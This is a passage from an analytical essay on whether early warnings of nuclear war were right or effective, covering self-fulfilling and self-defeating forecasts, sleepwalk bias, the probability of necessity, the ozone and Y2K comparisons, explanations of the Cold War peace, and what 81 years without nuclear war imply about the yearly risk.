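Forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons are easier to test this way, because countries acquire the bomb one at a time. Kennedy warned in 1963 of perhaps fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, and governments did work to prevent this, so his warning could have defeated itself. But his earlier figures, for 1964, were already at least twice the true count, and the treaty against the spread of the weapons did not open for signature until 1968. The reasoning behind these numbers therefore seems to have produced overestimates even before the treaty. The test is imperfect, because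 people had voiced worries about the spread since 1945, and those earlier warnings may already have slowed it.

### When a published forecast can still be right

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued in 1954 that a forecaster who knows that people will react to a forecast can normally still publish one that comes true. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, explains Grunberg and Modigliani's distinction between private predictions, which don't affect events, and public ones, which can.

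Suppose the risk of nuclear war over some period is 0.6 if nobody warns of it. When a trusted forecaster announces a probability f, governments take precautions in proportion, and the risk falls to 0.6 − 0.5f.

| Announced probability | Resulting risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

The forecaster calculates a risk of 0.6 and publishes it. The risk then drops to 0.3, so the published figure is twice the actual one. If she corrects it to 0.3, governments relax and the risk rises to 0.45. To find a self-consistent forecast, one that is correct after everyone has reacted to it, she sets the forecast f equal to the risk that results from publishing it. That gives f = 0.6 − 0.5f, so 1.5f = 0.6 and f = 0.4.

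Simon used a drawing to show why such a forecast must exist under fairly mild conditions. The announced probability runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting probability runs up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The curve of people's responses starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which extends the result to many variables.

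Buck thought this meant that the forecaster would keep correcting the forecast until it matched the public's reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood the theorem. In the example above, the corrections do approach 0.4. But if the risk starts at 0.9 and falls by 1.25 times the announced figure, with a floor of zero, the corrections never settle, because announcing 0.9 brings the risk to 0 and announcing 0 returns it to 0.9. A forecast of 0.4 is still self-consistent, and a forecaster who knows the rule can calculate it without trial and error.

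The hard part is knowing the rule by which a forecast changes the risk. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster has to know how people respond and even how far they believe the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses two different rules, one that moves the true probability towards the announced one and another that moves it towards 0.5 when the forecast is extreme. If the private probability is 0.6 and the forecaster announces 0.9, the rule in the table gives a risk of 0.15, a rule that moves the risk halfway to the forecast gives 0.75, and the rule that moves it towards 0.5 gives about 0.54. Nobody in 1945 could have said which of these was closest to how governments would behave.

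Palacio-Vera's own model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Someone who joins a peace campaign because nobody else seems to be joining is a hermit, and a government that arms because it expects its rival to arm is a tracker. When nearly everyone is a tracker, a fully believed forecast can make itself true even if there was no correct private forecast beforehand. But the model assumes a very large number of people, each with negligible influence, so it poorly describes a crisis between two governments.

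The theorem also fails if responses jump. Suppose governments ignore any announced risk below 0.5, which leaves the true risk at 0.6, but take drastic measures at 0.5 or above, which cut it to 0.2. Every forecast below 0.5 is then too low and every forecast from 0.5 up is too high, so no self-consistent forecast exists. Harel gives some ordinary causes of jumps, such as voters hearing poll results as round numbers and shoppers treating $40 very differently from $39.99.

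People can also respond in ways that nobody could have predicted. In another of Harel's examples, astronomers forecast that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, which prompts an engineer to invent a way to stop it. Russell's "something quite unforeseeable" allowed for this kind of response. People may also set out to prove the forecaster wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani conceded that the forecaster is then like a player of matching coins who has to show his coin first, but they thought this unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees, and suggests that firms under price controls may create shortages on purpose to discredit the official who set the price.

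Economists still disagree about how often a correct public forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, one may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one exists in most self-defeating cases.

A self-consistent forecast can also be a poor guide. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows, without assuming that outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts, that a forecaster's probabilities can match the outcomes in a demanding statistical sense while the expected error is as large as possible. Checking that such forecasts came true is therefore not enough to grade them.

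### Sleepwalk bias

A forecaster who publishes 0.6 in the example has mistakenly left out the reaction. The philosopher Stefan Schubert thinks people who forecast disasters often make this mistake, which he calls sleepwalk bias. They underestimate how hard others will work to avert a disaster, as if everyone would sleepwalk into it. One of his examples is Marx, who expected the ruling classes to fail to prevent a bloody revolution.

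Schubert suggests two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will interfere with it. Forecasters also confuse predicting with warning, so "this will happen unless we act" becomes "this will happen". They may have a motive for dropping the condition. Everyone expects people to respond to a danger, so a warning about what would happen if nobody did sounds academic. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming, and therefore more likely to prompt the action that prevents the disaster.

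The bias can be large. Suppose the chance of war is 90% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act. A warner who puts the chance of action at 10% should put the chance of war at 82%. If the chance of action is really 70%, the chance of war is 34%, so the forecast is 48 points too high even if the warner is entirely correct about the weapons.

This fits the early nuclear warners only partly. Russell was right that governments would refuse to pool their weapons, though he may have underestimated the value of smaller measures that he hadn't thought worth counting. It's also hard to know how common the bias is without a fair sample of warnings. Averted disasters come easily to mind, but so does the Second World War, which many people saw coming. Schubert claims only that the bias is one reason to lower an estimate, and that other reasons might outweigh it.

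### Jonah and Dupuy

The Hebrew Bible contains an early case. God sends Jonah to Nineveh, where he tells the people that their city will fall in forty days, an unconditional prediction with a deadline. The people fast and give up their wickedness, God spares them, and Jonah is furious. He says he had first run away because he knew God was merciful and would relent. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, Jonah's private prediction that God would relent was correct, even though his public prediction was wrong.

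He could have announced that the city would fall unless it repented, which would have been true. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy doubts that such conditional warnings work. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a paper he first gave in 2005, he argues that the main obstacle to preventing catastrophes is disbelief. People may have every reason to know that a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it, because they think of the future as unreal. In his view, they have to see the catastrophe as fixed, because one possibility among others doesn't move them.

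This produces what Dupuy calls the paradox of "enlightened doomsaying". The prophet must make the catastrophe credible enough to provoke action, but if the action works, the predicted future never existed. Dupuy rejects the usual solution, which treats the prediction as a description of what would have happened otherwise. He wants the prophet to look for a fixed point, a future that still comes about after people have heard of it. Certain catastrophe can't be that future, since people would prevent it. He therefore proposes an image of catastrophe frightening enough to make people block it, "barring an accident", which has some small probability ε.

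Dupuy means this as metaphysics, and he compares the result to a quantum state in which the catastrophe both does and doesn't happen. The underlying arithmetic is simpler. Suppose that people prevent the catastrophe completely if the announced risk is above zero, and become careless if it is zero. Then no announced forecast can be accurate. If prevention always fails with probability ε, however, a forecast of ε is correct as long as people still take so small a number seriously, and Dupuy's whole argument is that they wouldn't.

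The table has the same problem in a milder form. Announcing that war is certain lowers the risk to 0.1, the lowest figure available, but it is also the least accurate forecast. The accurate forecast leaves the risk at 0.4. A warner who cares only about survival therefore has a reason to exaggerate, but this works only while the audience doesn't realise it. Once listeners suspect that experts claim certainty for the public's own good, they will discount the next such claim, which may be sincere. Later readers have a similar difficulty with Snow, since they can't tell from his words alone whether he was sure or was trying to make his warning effective.

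Dupuy also noticed that when a catastrophe is prevented, people go back to thinking it was impossible, so the efforts to prevent it look useless.

### "My warning worked"

A critic can fairly complain that this reasoning excuses every false prophet, even one who warned that bicycles would ruin civilisation. Warners can claim that they were right if the catastrophe happens and that their warning worked if it doesn't.

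The excuse that a warning prevented the catastrophe is easier to refute than it looks, because it depends on a chain of events. Somebody must have heard the warning and acted differently because of it, and that action must have affected the cause of the danger. If a caretaker says his notice about the wiring saved the building, but nobody touched the wiring, he is wrong. If an electrician replaced the fuse box, the residents can check the old one for scorch marks. For the nuclear alarm, the equivalent evidence would be records of what leaders feared, who had made them fear it and what they decided not to do.

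The complaint is much stronger against a warner who invents the excuse afterwards. To avoid it, a warner has to state beforehand the event, the deadline, which actions would count as heeding the warning, and how probable the event is with and without those actions. It also helps to name a sign of danger that should appear even if people avert the event, such as a number of serious false alarms.

Snow came fairly close, but he left room to argue about whether his condition had been met. He could have put the chance of a nuclear explosion by 1970, apart from tests, at 90% if the superpowers had more long-range missiles by then and at 20% if they had fewer. They had more, so the 90% forecast would have applied, and he would have had no excuse for the miss.

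The 20% would have remained untested, and a warner can attach almost any probability to the outcome of a course of action that nobody takes. A partial remedy is for the warner to write a second forecast of what will actually happen, including the reaction to the warning, and keep it sealed until the deadline. Jonah would have scored well on this second forecast, because he expected God to spare Nineveh.

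Naming the remedy beforehand also limits the credit a warner can claim. The Oak Ridge scientists can't say that their warning worked by encouraging treaties or caution, because they had denied that anything short of a world government would be enough. Kennedy has a stronger claim to credit for his 1963 warning, because he openly allowed that prevention might succeed. He omitted only the number of nuclear powers he expected if it did.

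## Whether the warnings deserve credit for the peace

The correct-warning verdict is that the nuclear warners were right and the world avoided a nuclear war because people listened. Kennedy's 1963 warning about the spread of the weapons is a good candidate, since his government went on to do what he said was needed. But the verdict has four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. The danger was real.
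2. The warnings changed what governments did.
3. Those changes lowered the risk of war.
4. Without them, a war would probably have come.

Someone can accept the first three and still reject the fourth. If a building has a 30% risk of fire over the winter and a new fuse box cuts it to 10%, the electrician did something useful, but the building would probably have survived anyway.

### The probability of necessity

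The fourth premise is about the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a catastrophe would have come had people not acted, given that they did act and none came. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it in 1999 for any pair of events, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much we can learn about it from data. Epidemiologists ask the same question when they ask whether a patient who breathed in a chemical and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure.

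Suppose government precautions cut the risk of nuclear war over some period from 30% to 10%, and imagine 100 copies of that period. 70 of the copies would stay peaceful without precautions, and 90 would with them. If precautions never start a war, those 90 include the original 70, so the precautions prevented a war in 20 of the 90 peaceful copies, or about 22%. People living in a peaceful copy can't tell whether it is one of the 20 or one of the 70, so they should think it about 22% likely that the precautions prevented a war.

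If the risk without precautions was 60%, only 40 of 100 copies would have stayed peaceful anyway, so the probability of necessity is (0.9 − 0.4)/0.9, or about 56%.

Courts have often held a company responsible for an illness if its product more than doubled the risk, because the probability of necessity is then above one half. The same test is hard to pass for peace, because precautions would have to more than double its chance. Since no chance exceeds 100%, precautions probably made the difference only if war was more likely than not without them. Someone who puts that risk at 30% should therefore reject the fourth premise, even though they believe the danger was grave.

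The formula depends on two assumptions. The first, exogeneity (no confounding), is that whatever led governments to take precautions didn't also affect the chance of war in some other way. This assumption fails whenever governments take more care in more dangerous crises. Suppose they took precautions in the 50 gravest of 100 crises, and 45 of those ended peacefully, while 48 of the 50 mildest ended peacefully without precautions. Comparing the two groups makes the precautions look harmful, even if only 20 of the grave crises would have ended peacefully without them. In that case, the precautions made the difference in 25 of the 45 grave crises that ended peacefully, which is again 56%.

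Monotonicity means that precautions never cause a war that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If they sometimes do, the formula gives only a minimum. In the first example, precautions might have prevented all 30 wars and started 10 new ones. The risk would still fall from 30% to 10%, but the precautions would have prevented war in 30 of the 90 peaceful copies, or 33%. The true figure could be anywhere from 22% to 33%, and counting wars and peaces can't narrow that range. As *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) points out, without monotonicity the probability can exceed 50% even where the courts' doubling test isn't met.

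In medicine, the percentages come from large numbers of patients. There was only one Cold War, so a figure such as 30% or 10% for it has to come from an argument about why governments behaved as they did.

### From the precautions to the warnings

The people who called for precautions may deserve much less credit than the precautions. Suppose again that precautions cut the risk from 60% to 10%, and that public warnings made governments certain to take them. If officials had an 80% chance of taking the same precautions anyway, the risk without the warnings was 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%. The probability that the warnings made the difference is then (0.9 − 0.8)/0.9, or about 11%, compared with 56% for the precautions. If the risk without precautions was only 30%, the probability for the warnings falls to about 4%.

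An 80% chance isn't outlandish, because Stimson and other officials were frightened before the public had heard of the bomb. In the 4% example, the warners lowered the risk of nuclear war from 14% to 10%. That would justify an enormous effort, even though they couldn't claim afterwards that they had probably brought about the peace.

### The ozone layer

The ozone warning passes all four tests about as well as any warning could. In 1974 chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Laboratory work and atmospheric measurements confirmed their hypothesis, and governments made agreements that largely stopped CFC production.

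Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated the world that these agreements avoided. They assumed that nobody regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and that production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Large losses last all year around both poles, whereas the real Antarctic ozone hole is seasonal. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

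The weakest part of this is the assumed 3% growth in production, which is a guess about how people would have behaved. Consumers might have given up spray cans without a treaty, and manufacturers might have found cheaper substitutes. But if production had kept growing at close to that rate, severe damage would have been close to certain, so the probability of necessity for the agreements is close to 1.

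The warning deserves much of this credit too. CFCs were useful, and nobody could see or smell them doing harm. Without the scientists, governments would have had no reason to restrict them. Nuclear weapons are different because any government could see the ruins of Hiroshima.

### The millennium bug

The evidence on the Y2K computer fault is less clear and probably closer to the nuclear case. Programmers had saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. People predicted blackouts, lost bank records and, at the extreme, the end of the world as they knew it. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) cites estimates that Australia spent A$12 billion on the problem and the world as much as US$500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

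The people who had done the millennium bug repairs took credit for the absence of disaster. In the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, the computer scientist Anthony Finkelstein objected that they were like a man selling tiger repellent in Golders Green, a London suburb, who claims that tigers would have hurt his customers if not for his foresight.

Unlike the Cold War, Y2K had something like a control group, because some countries did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Countries in Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored it. The American and Australian governments planned to evacuate most of their embassy staff from some of the unprepared countries, and a British body advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks. Quiggin notes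 that little went wrong in these places, or in the many small businesses and schools that had done no repairs. He concludes that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted and that for most systems the right policy was to fix faults as they appeared.

In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reached the opposite conclusion, that the American effort, which cost an estimated $100 billion, was justified. The committee admitted some surprise at how well other countries had done. It suggested that they had relied less on computers than anyone knew, had made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders noticed, and had emergency plans that worked. Many had also simply set their clocks back.

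Quiggin thinks it absurd to call Italy too backward to be vulnerable, especially since the usual account of the bug held that old equipment was the most dangerous. He adds that if borrowing solutions from the Americans worked for the laggards, as some argue, Australia could have waited and borrowed them too.

This last reply shows that the warning and the remedy might deserve separate credit. People set back clocks as a precaution because they had heard about the bug. If that was enough, the warning helped to prevent trouble, but most of the expensive remedy did not. Similarly, someone who raised the nuclear alarm could have been right to frighten people but wrong that only a world government would save them.

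Some of the faults were certainly real. Thomas (2017), who had led Y2K work for the consultants Deloitte & Touche, describes in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* a 1997 test in which Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant forward to the end of 1999. The security system locked up, and nobody could get in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that a tenth of them used dates. Of those, 4%, or about three, had a fault, and any one of these could have stopped a production line.

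Thomas also passes on a report of a related fault at two aluminium plants, which comes close to an experiment. At the end of the leap year 1996, one plant shut down and suffered damage because its software couldn't handle a 366th day. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard what had happened, switched to manual control and avoided the shutdown. The warning they received has a probability of necessity near 1, because the first plant had no warning and shut down.

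The forecasts of a general collapse did much worse. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machines to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, tests pointed to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Quiggin adds that a consulting firm had expected 35% of all Y2K failures to occur during 1999. No critical system failures were reported that year, so the best forecast for 2000 was that there would be none then either.

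The correct verdict on Y2K therefore depends on which warning we mean. Warnings that a payroll system would miscalculate were often right, but civilisation would not have stopped even without the repairs. Few of the people involved seem to accept this distinction. In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years afterwards, Quiggin says hardly anyone has changed their mind and nobody has done a serious evaluation. He had earlier pointed out that officials had little to lose by overspending, because they could say the programme had worked if nothing went wrong, whereas a sceptic would be blamed for any failure.

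### Mueller's case that war was unlikely anyway

Historians and political scientists can't compare the nuclear peace with the record of a pair of hostile superpowers that heard no warnings, because no such pair exists. They have to argue about causes instead.

Mueller's argument leaves the warners with the least credit. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would very probably have avoided a world war even if nobody had invented the bomb. He gave four reasons. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and the survivors didn't want another. The two countries able to start a world war were also the big winners of the last one, and each was comfortable in its own sphere. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct, Hitler-style conquest. Leaders on both sides believed that a small war could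 easily grow into an intolerable one.

Mueller disputes the usual argument that only the American bomb stopped Stalin from taking Western Europe. He doubts that Stalin wanted it enough to run the risk, or had the strength to seize it quickly. Even if Stalin had seized it, the United States could have mobilised as it had after 1941 and worn him down. Stalin knew what such a mobilisation could produce, because the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots during the war.

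Mueller also cites the Korean War. The United States had a vast lead in atomic weapons in 1950, yet Stalin at least acquiesced in the North's invasion of the South. Mueller thinks Stalin was deterred from trying again by how quickly the Americans had entered a war over a place they had called peripheral. He compares a nuclear war to a jump from the 50th floor and another world war to a jump from the 5th. He argues that the first is more frightening, but that anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both.

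He therefore calls the peace "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. If he is right, removing just the warnings, just the treaties or just the weapons would have changed almost nothing.

The argument explains well why neither side wanted a war, but Mueller concedes that nobody can rerun those decades without nuclear weapons to test it. An essay in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* makes the same point and adds a better objection, that nuclear weapons left no doubt about what a war would do and so removed the temptation to look for a clever plan to win quickly. Mueller's own history supports this. He says the governments that started both world wars did so because they thought they could avoid a long war of attrition. The horror of the First World War did not prevent that mistake in 1939, and memories of the Second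 might not have prevented it in, say, 1975.

He answers that by 1945 the powers that had wanted new territory in 1939 could no longer start a world war. But he also grants that a reckless leader like Hitler could have come to power in a major country, and that nuclear weapons would then have made a big war less likely. He considers this extra insurance against an improbable disaster, though someone who thinks such a leader more likely would value it more.

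### Deterrence

Many strategists think the weapons themselves kept the peace. Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz, whom Mueller quotes and disputes, put the probability of war between the United States and Russia at "practically nil" because of each side's military preparations and the fear of escalation.

On this explanation, the warners were right about what a nuclear war would be like but deserve little credit for preventing one, because leaders could learn what the weapons did from Hiroshima and from their own tests. Russell and the Oak Ridge scientists also wanted nations to give the weapons up to an international authority. If mutual fear kept the peace, governments may have been safer for ignoring that advice. The warners can reply that a world authority would have removed the danger altogether, but nobody tried it, so we can only compare the actual peace with a hypothetical one.

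### The taboo

Deterrence doesn't easily explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons against enemies who had none, as in Vietnam. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral revulsion against the weapons developed after 1945 and restrained American leaders. Some of the records show officials who wanted to be able to use the weapons and felt that opinion prevented it. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told colleagues that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Such records are some evidence against sceptics' replies that the bomb was of little use in a jungle or that Washington feared the Soviet response.

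The second premise requires this kind of evidence, which shows an official who knew what the public thought and found it an obstacle. It's less clear how much of the public's feeling came from the warners. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, and no campaign had persuaded him of that. The survivors' testimony and the scientists' articles probably helped to turn one man's horror into a lasting rule, but both drew their material from the bombing itself.

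The taboo also covers a different event from the one most warners had in mind. A president who won't drop a nuclear bomb on Vietnam might still answer a Soviet attack with his full nuclear arsenal. The taboo lowers the risk of a world war mainly by preventing smaller nuclear wars that could grow into one.

### Protest and arms control

The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the warners the most credit. In *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, his three-volume history of the disarmament movement, he argues that popular protest pushed unwilling governments into restraint and helped prevent nuclear war.

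There is a good case for crediting the warnings with the ban on nuclear tests, because most of the steps from warning to treaty can be traced. In the 1950s scientists warned that fallout from the tests was harming people's health. Thousands of them signed a petition that the chemist Linus Pauling took to the United Nations in 1958, and later that year the nuclear powers suspended testing. Norman Cousins, an editor who had helped found an American campaign against the tests, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months before the 1963 treaty.

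The treaty certainly reduced fallout, but it let the superpowers keep testing underground, and their arsenals kept growing. Whether it also reduced the risk of war depends on how much the habit of negotiating helped, which historians cannot measure. For war, then, the second premise is well supported, but the third is much less so.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed

The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons ought to be easier to assess, because researchers can compare many countries. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the optimists' case. Members must accept international inspections, which make cheating riskier. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has built the bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan, which built it, never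 joined.

We would expect this pattern even if the treaty did nothing. A government that wants a bomb has a good reason not to sign, and one that doesn't want a bomb loses little by signing. The desire for a bomb affects both membership and the outcome, so the exogeneity assumption fails, this time in a way that makes the treaty look more effective than it is.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each government was to join such treaties. They concluded in 2016 that membership made countries less likely to seek the bomb. Other researchers disagree. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 quantitative studies, finds that their results vary, and examines whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all. Without an agreed estimate of how many bombs the treaty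 prevented, there is no agreed number to credit to Kennedy's warning. Still, there is some statistical evidence that the treaty worked, and most of the warners have no comparable evidence.

### Luck

Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, argues that scholars of nuclear weapons have neglected luck, although political and military leaders have long acknowledged it. He attributes part of the neglect to a bias that comes from having survived. Weiner (2023) says the usual stories of nuclear accidents and misunderstandings encourage this. In these stories calm judgment prevails and safeguards work, which suggests that deterrence tends to fail safely. The alternative, which she takes from Pelopidas, is that the escapes were coincidences.

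Calling the world lucky means that the risk of war remained high after everyone had taken precautions, and war still didn't happen. It doesn't identify a cause of peace, as crediting a treaty would. Luck therefore supports the first premise and weakens the third, because the more the peace depended on it, the more reason people had to be afraid and the less their fear can have done to make them safe. Evidence of near misses makes it harder to argue that a warner was both right and effective.

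### Warnings that could have made things worse

Some of the advice that came with the alarm was dangerous. In 1945 Russell had mentioned, without much hope, that the United States might force other countries to disarm while it alone had the bomb. Over the next three years he came to recommend something close to this. He argued that the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons and threaten it with war if it refused. He later denied having favoured a preventive war, but admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959. He explained that he had expected the Soviets to give way, though he accepted that a threat is useless if one isn't prepared to carry it out.

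His reasoning followed from his confidence in the prediction. Suppose a war in 1948 would have done 60% as much harm as a later war in which both sides had the bomb. Suppose also that the threat had an even chance of starting the 1948 war, and would otherwise have ended the danger for good. The expected harm of making the threat is then 30% of the harm of the later war. Making the threat therefore makes sense to someone who is certain the later war will come, but not to someone who puts its probability at 20%. Overestimating the danger of nuclear war could have led directly to one.

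Western governments didn't take the advice. According to Mueller, the American general Omar Bradley was among those who argued against a preventive attack. He called it "folly" because the Soviets could still respond by invading Western Europe, which would mean another long and bloody struggle like the Second World War. In this case, the memory of that war helped discourage a preventive attack.

Fear could also have raised the risk more slowly, by feeding the kind of arms race that Merton described. Monotonicity is therefore a doubtful assumption for the alarm as a whole. Some warnings may have made war less likely and others more likely, and the peace is compatible with both.

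### How much credit each explanation leaves

The figures below are invented, but they show how differently the same warnings count under each explanation. The last column assumes that the warnings never caused a war.

| Main reason for the peace | Risk of war without the warnings | Risk with them | Probability that the warnings made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side wanted a major war (Mueller) | 5% | 4% | 1% |
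| Deterrence | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Taboo and protest (Tannenwald, Wittner) | 50% | 15% | 41% |
| Luck (Pelopidas) | 60% | 50% | 20% |

Someone who began with equal confidence in all four can imagine 100 histories for each row. Of the 400 histories, 323 are peaceful, and in 48 of those, or about 15%, the peace depended on the warnings. The row for luck has less weight in this percentage than the others because fewer of its histories are peaceful.

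On these numbers, the fourth premise fails, even though the warnings reduced the average risk of war from about 31% to about 19%. The probability of necessity would exceed one half only if a reader were nearly sure of the row for taboo and protest and also raised its first figure from 50% to more than 57.5%. Dulles's complaint and the test ban are good evidence that officials felt the pressure of public alarm, but neither shows that a nuclear war was more likely than not without that alarm.

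## What 81 years without nuclear war show about the risk

Nobody can be sure whether the early nuclear alarm helped prevent a war. On the unresolved-risk verdict, the catastrophe the warners feared may have been quite probable even though it didn't happen, and it may still happen. Critics can fairly object that this verdict protects the warners forever, because they might always turn out to be right in some later year. But every year without a nuclear war is some evidence against them, and how much depends on how large a risk they claimed and whether they gave a date.

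### Warnings with and without a deadline

Medical researchers have the same difficulty. Suppose they follow 100 patients for five years, and 40 are alive when the study ends. The researchers know only that these 40 lived for more than five years. Each is a censored observation, a case whose outcome is still unknown when the study ends. The researchers should count every year that the 40 lived through as a year in which death was possible and didn't happen. Recording them as cured would be wrong, and leaving them out would limit the data to patients who died during the study.

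Snow's warning could be scored in 1970, when its deadline passed, but a warning without a deadline stays open. In early 1946 Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago, told American radio listeners that war meant atomic bombs and that "atomic bombs mean suicide". The History News Network's *Bye Bye, World* quotes him and ends with another open-ended warning, that without enforced disarmament the end will come "sooner or later".

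Some modern forecasts have also expired, while others are still running. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists several older surveys. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29% that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, so that forecast has 21 years to run. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median probability of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years, a period that ended in 2015.

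In autumn 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, forecasters made several short-term estimates of the risk. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects some of them. The probability on one prediction market was 11% for a hostile detonation within two months, and the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 16% for a Russian detonation in Ukraine within a year. Neither happened. That doesn't refute a forecast of 16%, though the forecast would receive a small penalty under a scoring rule.

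### The probability of 81 quiet years

The phrase "sooner or later" omits the hazard rate, which is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate stays constant at any level above zero, a nuclear war will almost certainly happen eventually. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares this to a 1% chance of a long delay on each flight. A traveller who takes 100 flights has a 63% chance of at least one long delay. At a yearly risk of 0.001%, it would take about 69,000 years for the chance of a war to reach one half. "Sooner or later" would still be true, but few people would reorganise world politics because of a risk that small.

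Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, distinguish the average number of wars per year, λ, from the probability of at least one war in t years, which is 1 − e^(−λt). At an average of 0.1 wars a year, the probability of at least one in a year is 9.5% rather than 10%. For smaller risks the difference hardly matters.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war is h, the probability of getting through 81 years without one is (1 − h)^81.

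| Yearly risk | Probability of 81 quiet years | Chance of war in the next 100 years at the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Above 99.9% |

The 81 years without nuclear war are strong evidence against the most extreme alarm, because they are almost 5,000 times as probable at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 10%. But they are only about twice as probable at 0.1% as at 1%, and it would take another 250 years without nuclear war to raise that Bayes factor from 2 to 20. Someone who started by giving the five rates in the table equal probability would now give 59% to a yearly risk of 0.1%, 28% to 1%, 12% to 2%, 1% to 5% and almost nothing to 10%.

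The 81 years without nuclear war are much stronger evidence against some warnings than against others. A 95% chance of nuclear war within 50 years implies a risk of about 5.8% a year, and at that rate the probability of 81 years without one is below 1%. A one in three chance within a century implies a risk of only 0.4% a year, which raises that probability to 72%. Yet a one in three chance of losing civilisation within a century would surely make an age decisive.

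The 81 years without nuclear war barely count against this more moderate claim, but they don't support it. If the yearly risk were 0.01%, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years would be about 99%, so the record slightly favours the view that the danger was imaginary. It sets a rough upper limit on the risk but no lower limit, so any argument that the danger was substantial needs other evidence.

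Under Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord used for his prior, 81 years without a nuclear war imply a 1 in 83 chance, or about 1.2%, of one in the next year. The rule also gives almost even odds of another 81 years without one. It starts by treating every yearly risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which favors the early warnings because it implies a 50% chance of war in the first year. A common alternative that the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed gives about 0.6% for the next year. The plausible range is wide under Laplace's assumption, with a 90% probability that the yearly risk is between about 0.06% and 3.6%.

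### Why the risk was probably not constant

All of this arithmetic assumes the same risk every year, which is almost certainly false. Baum and colleagues point out that each year's risk depends on world politics at the time. They also reject counting 1945 as one nuclear war in 72 years, which would give about 1.4% a year, because only one country had the bomb then and it had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

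The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman thinks the risk peaked during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody can tell when the next such crisis will come.

Suppose the risk of nuclear war was one in three in 1962 and 0.1% in each of the other 80 years. The chance of getting through all 81 years without one would be 62%, the same as with a constant annual risk of 0.6%. Anyone who inferred today's risk from the whole period would therefore put it six times too high. If the risk is growing, the same method would underestimate today's risk.

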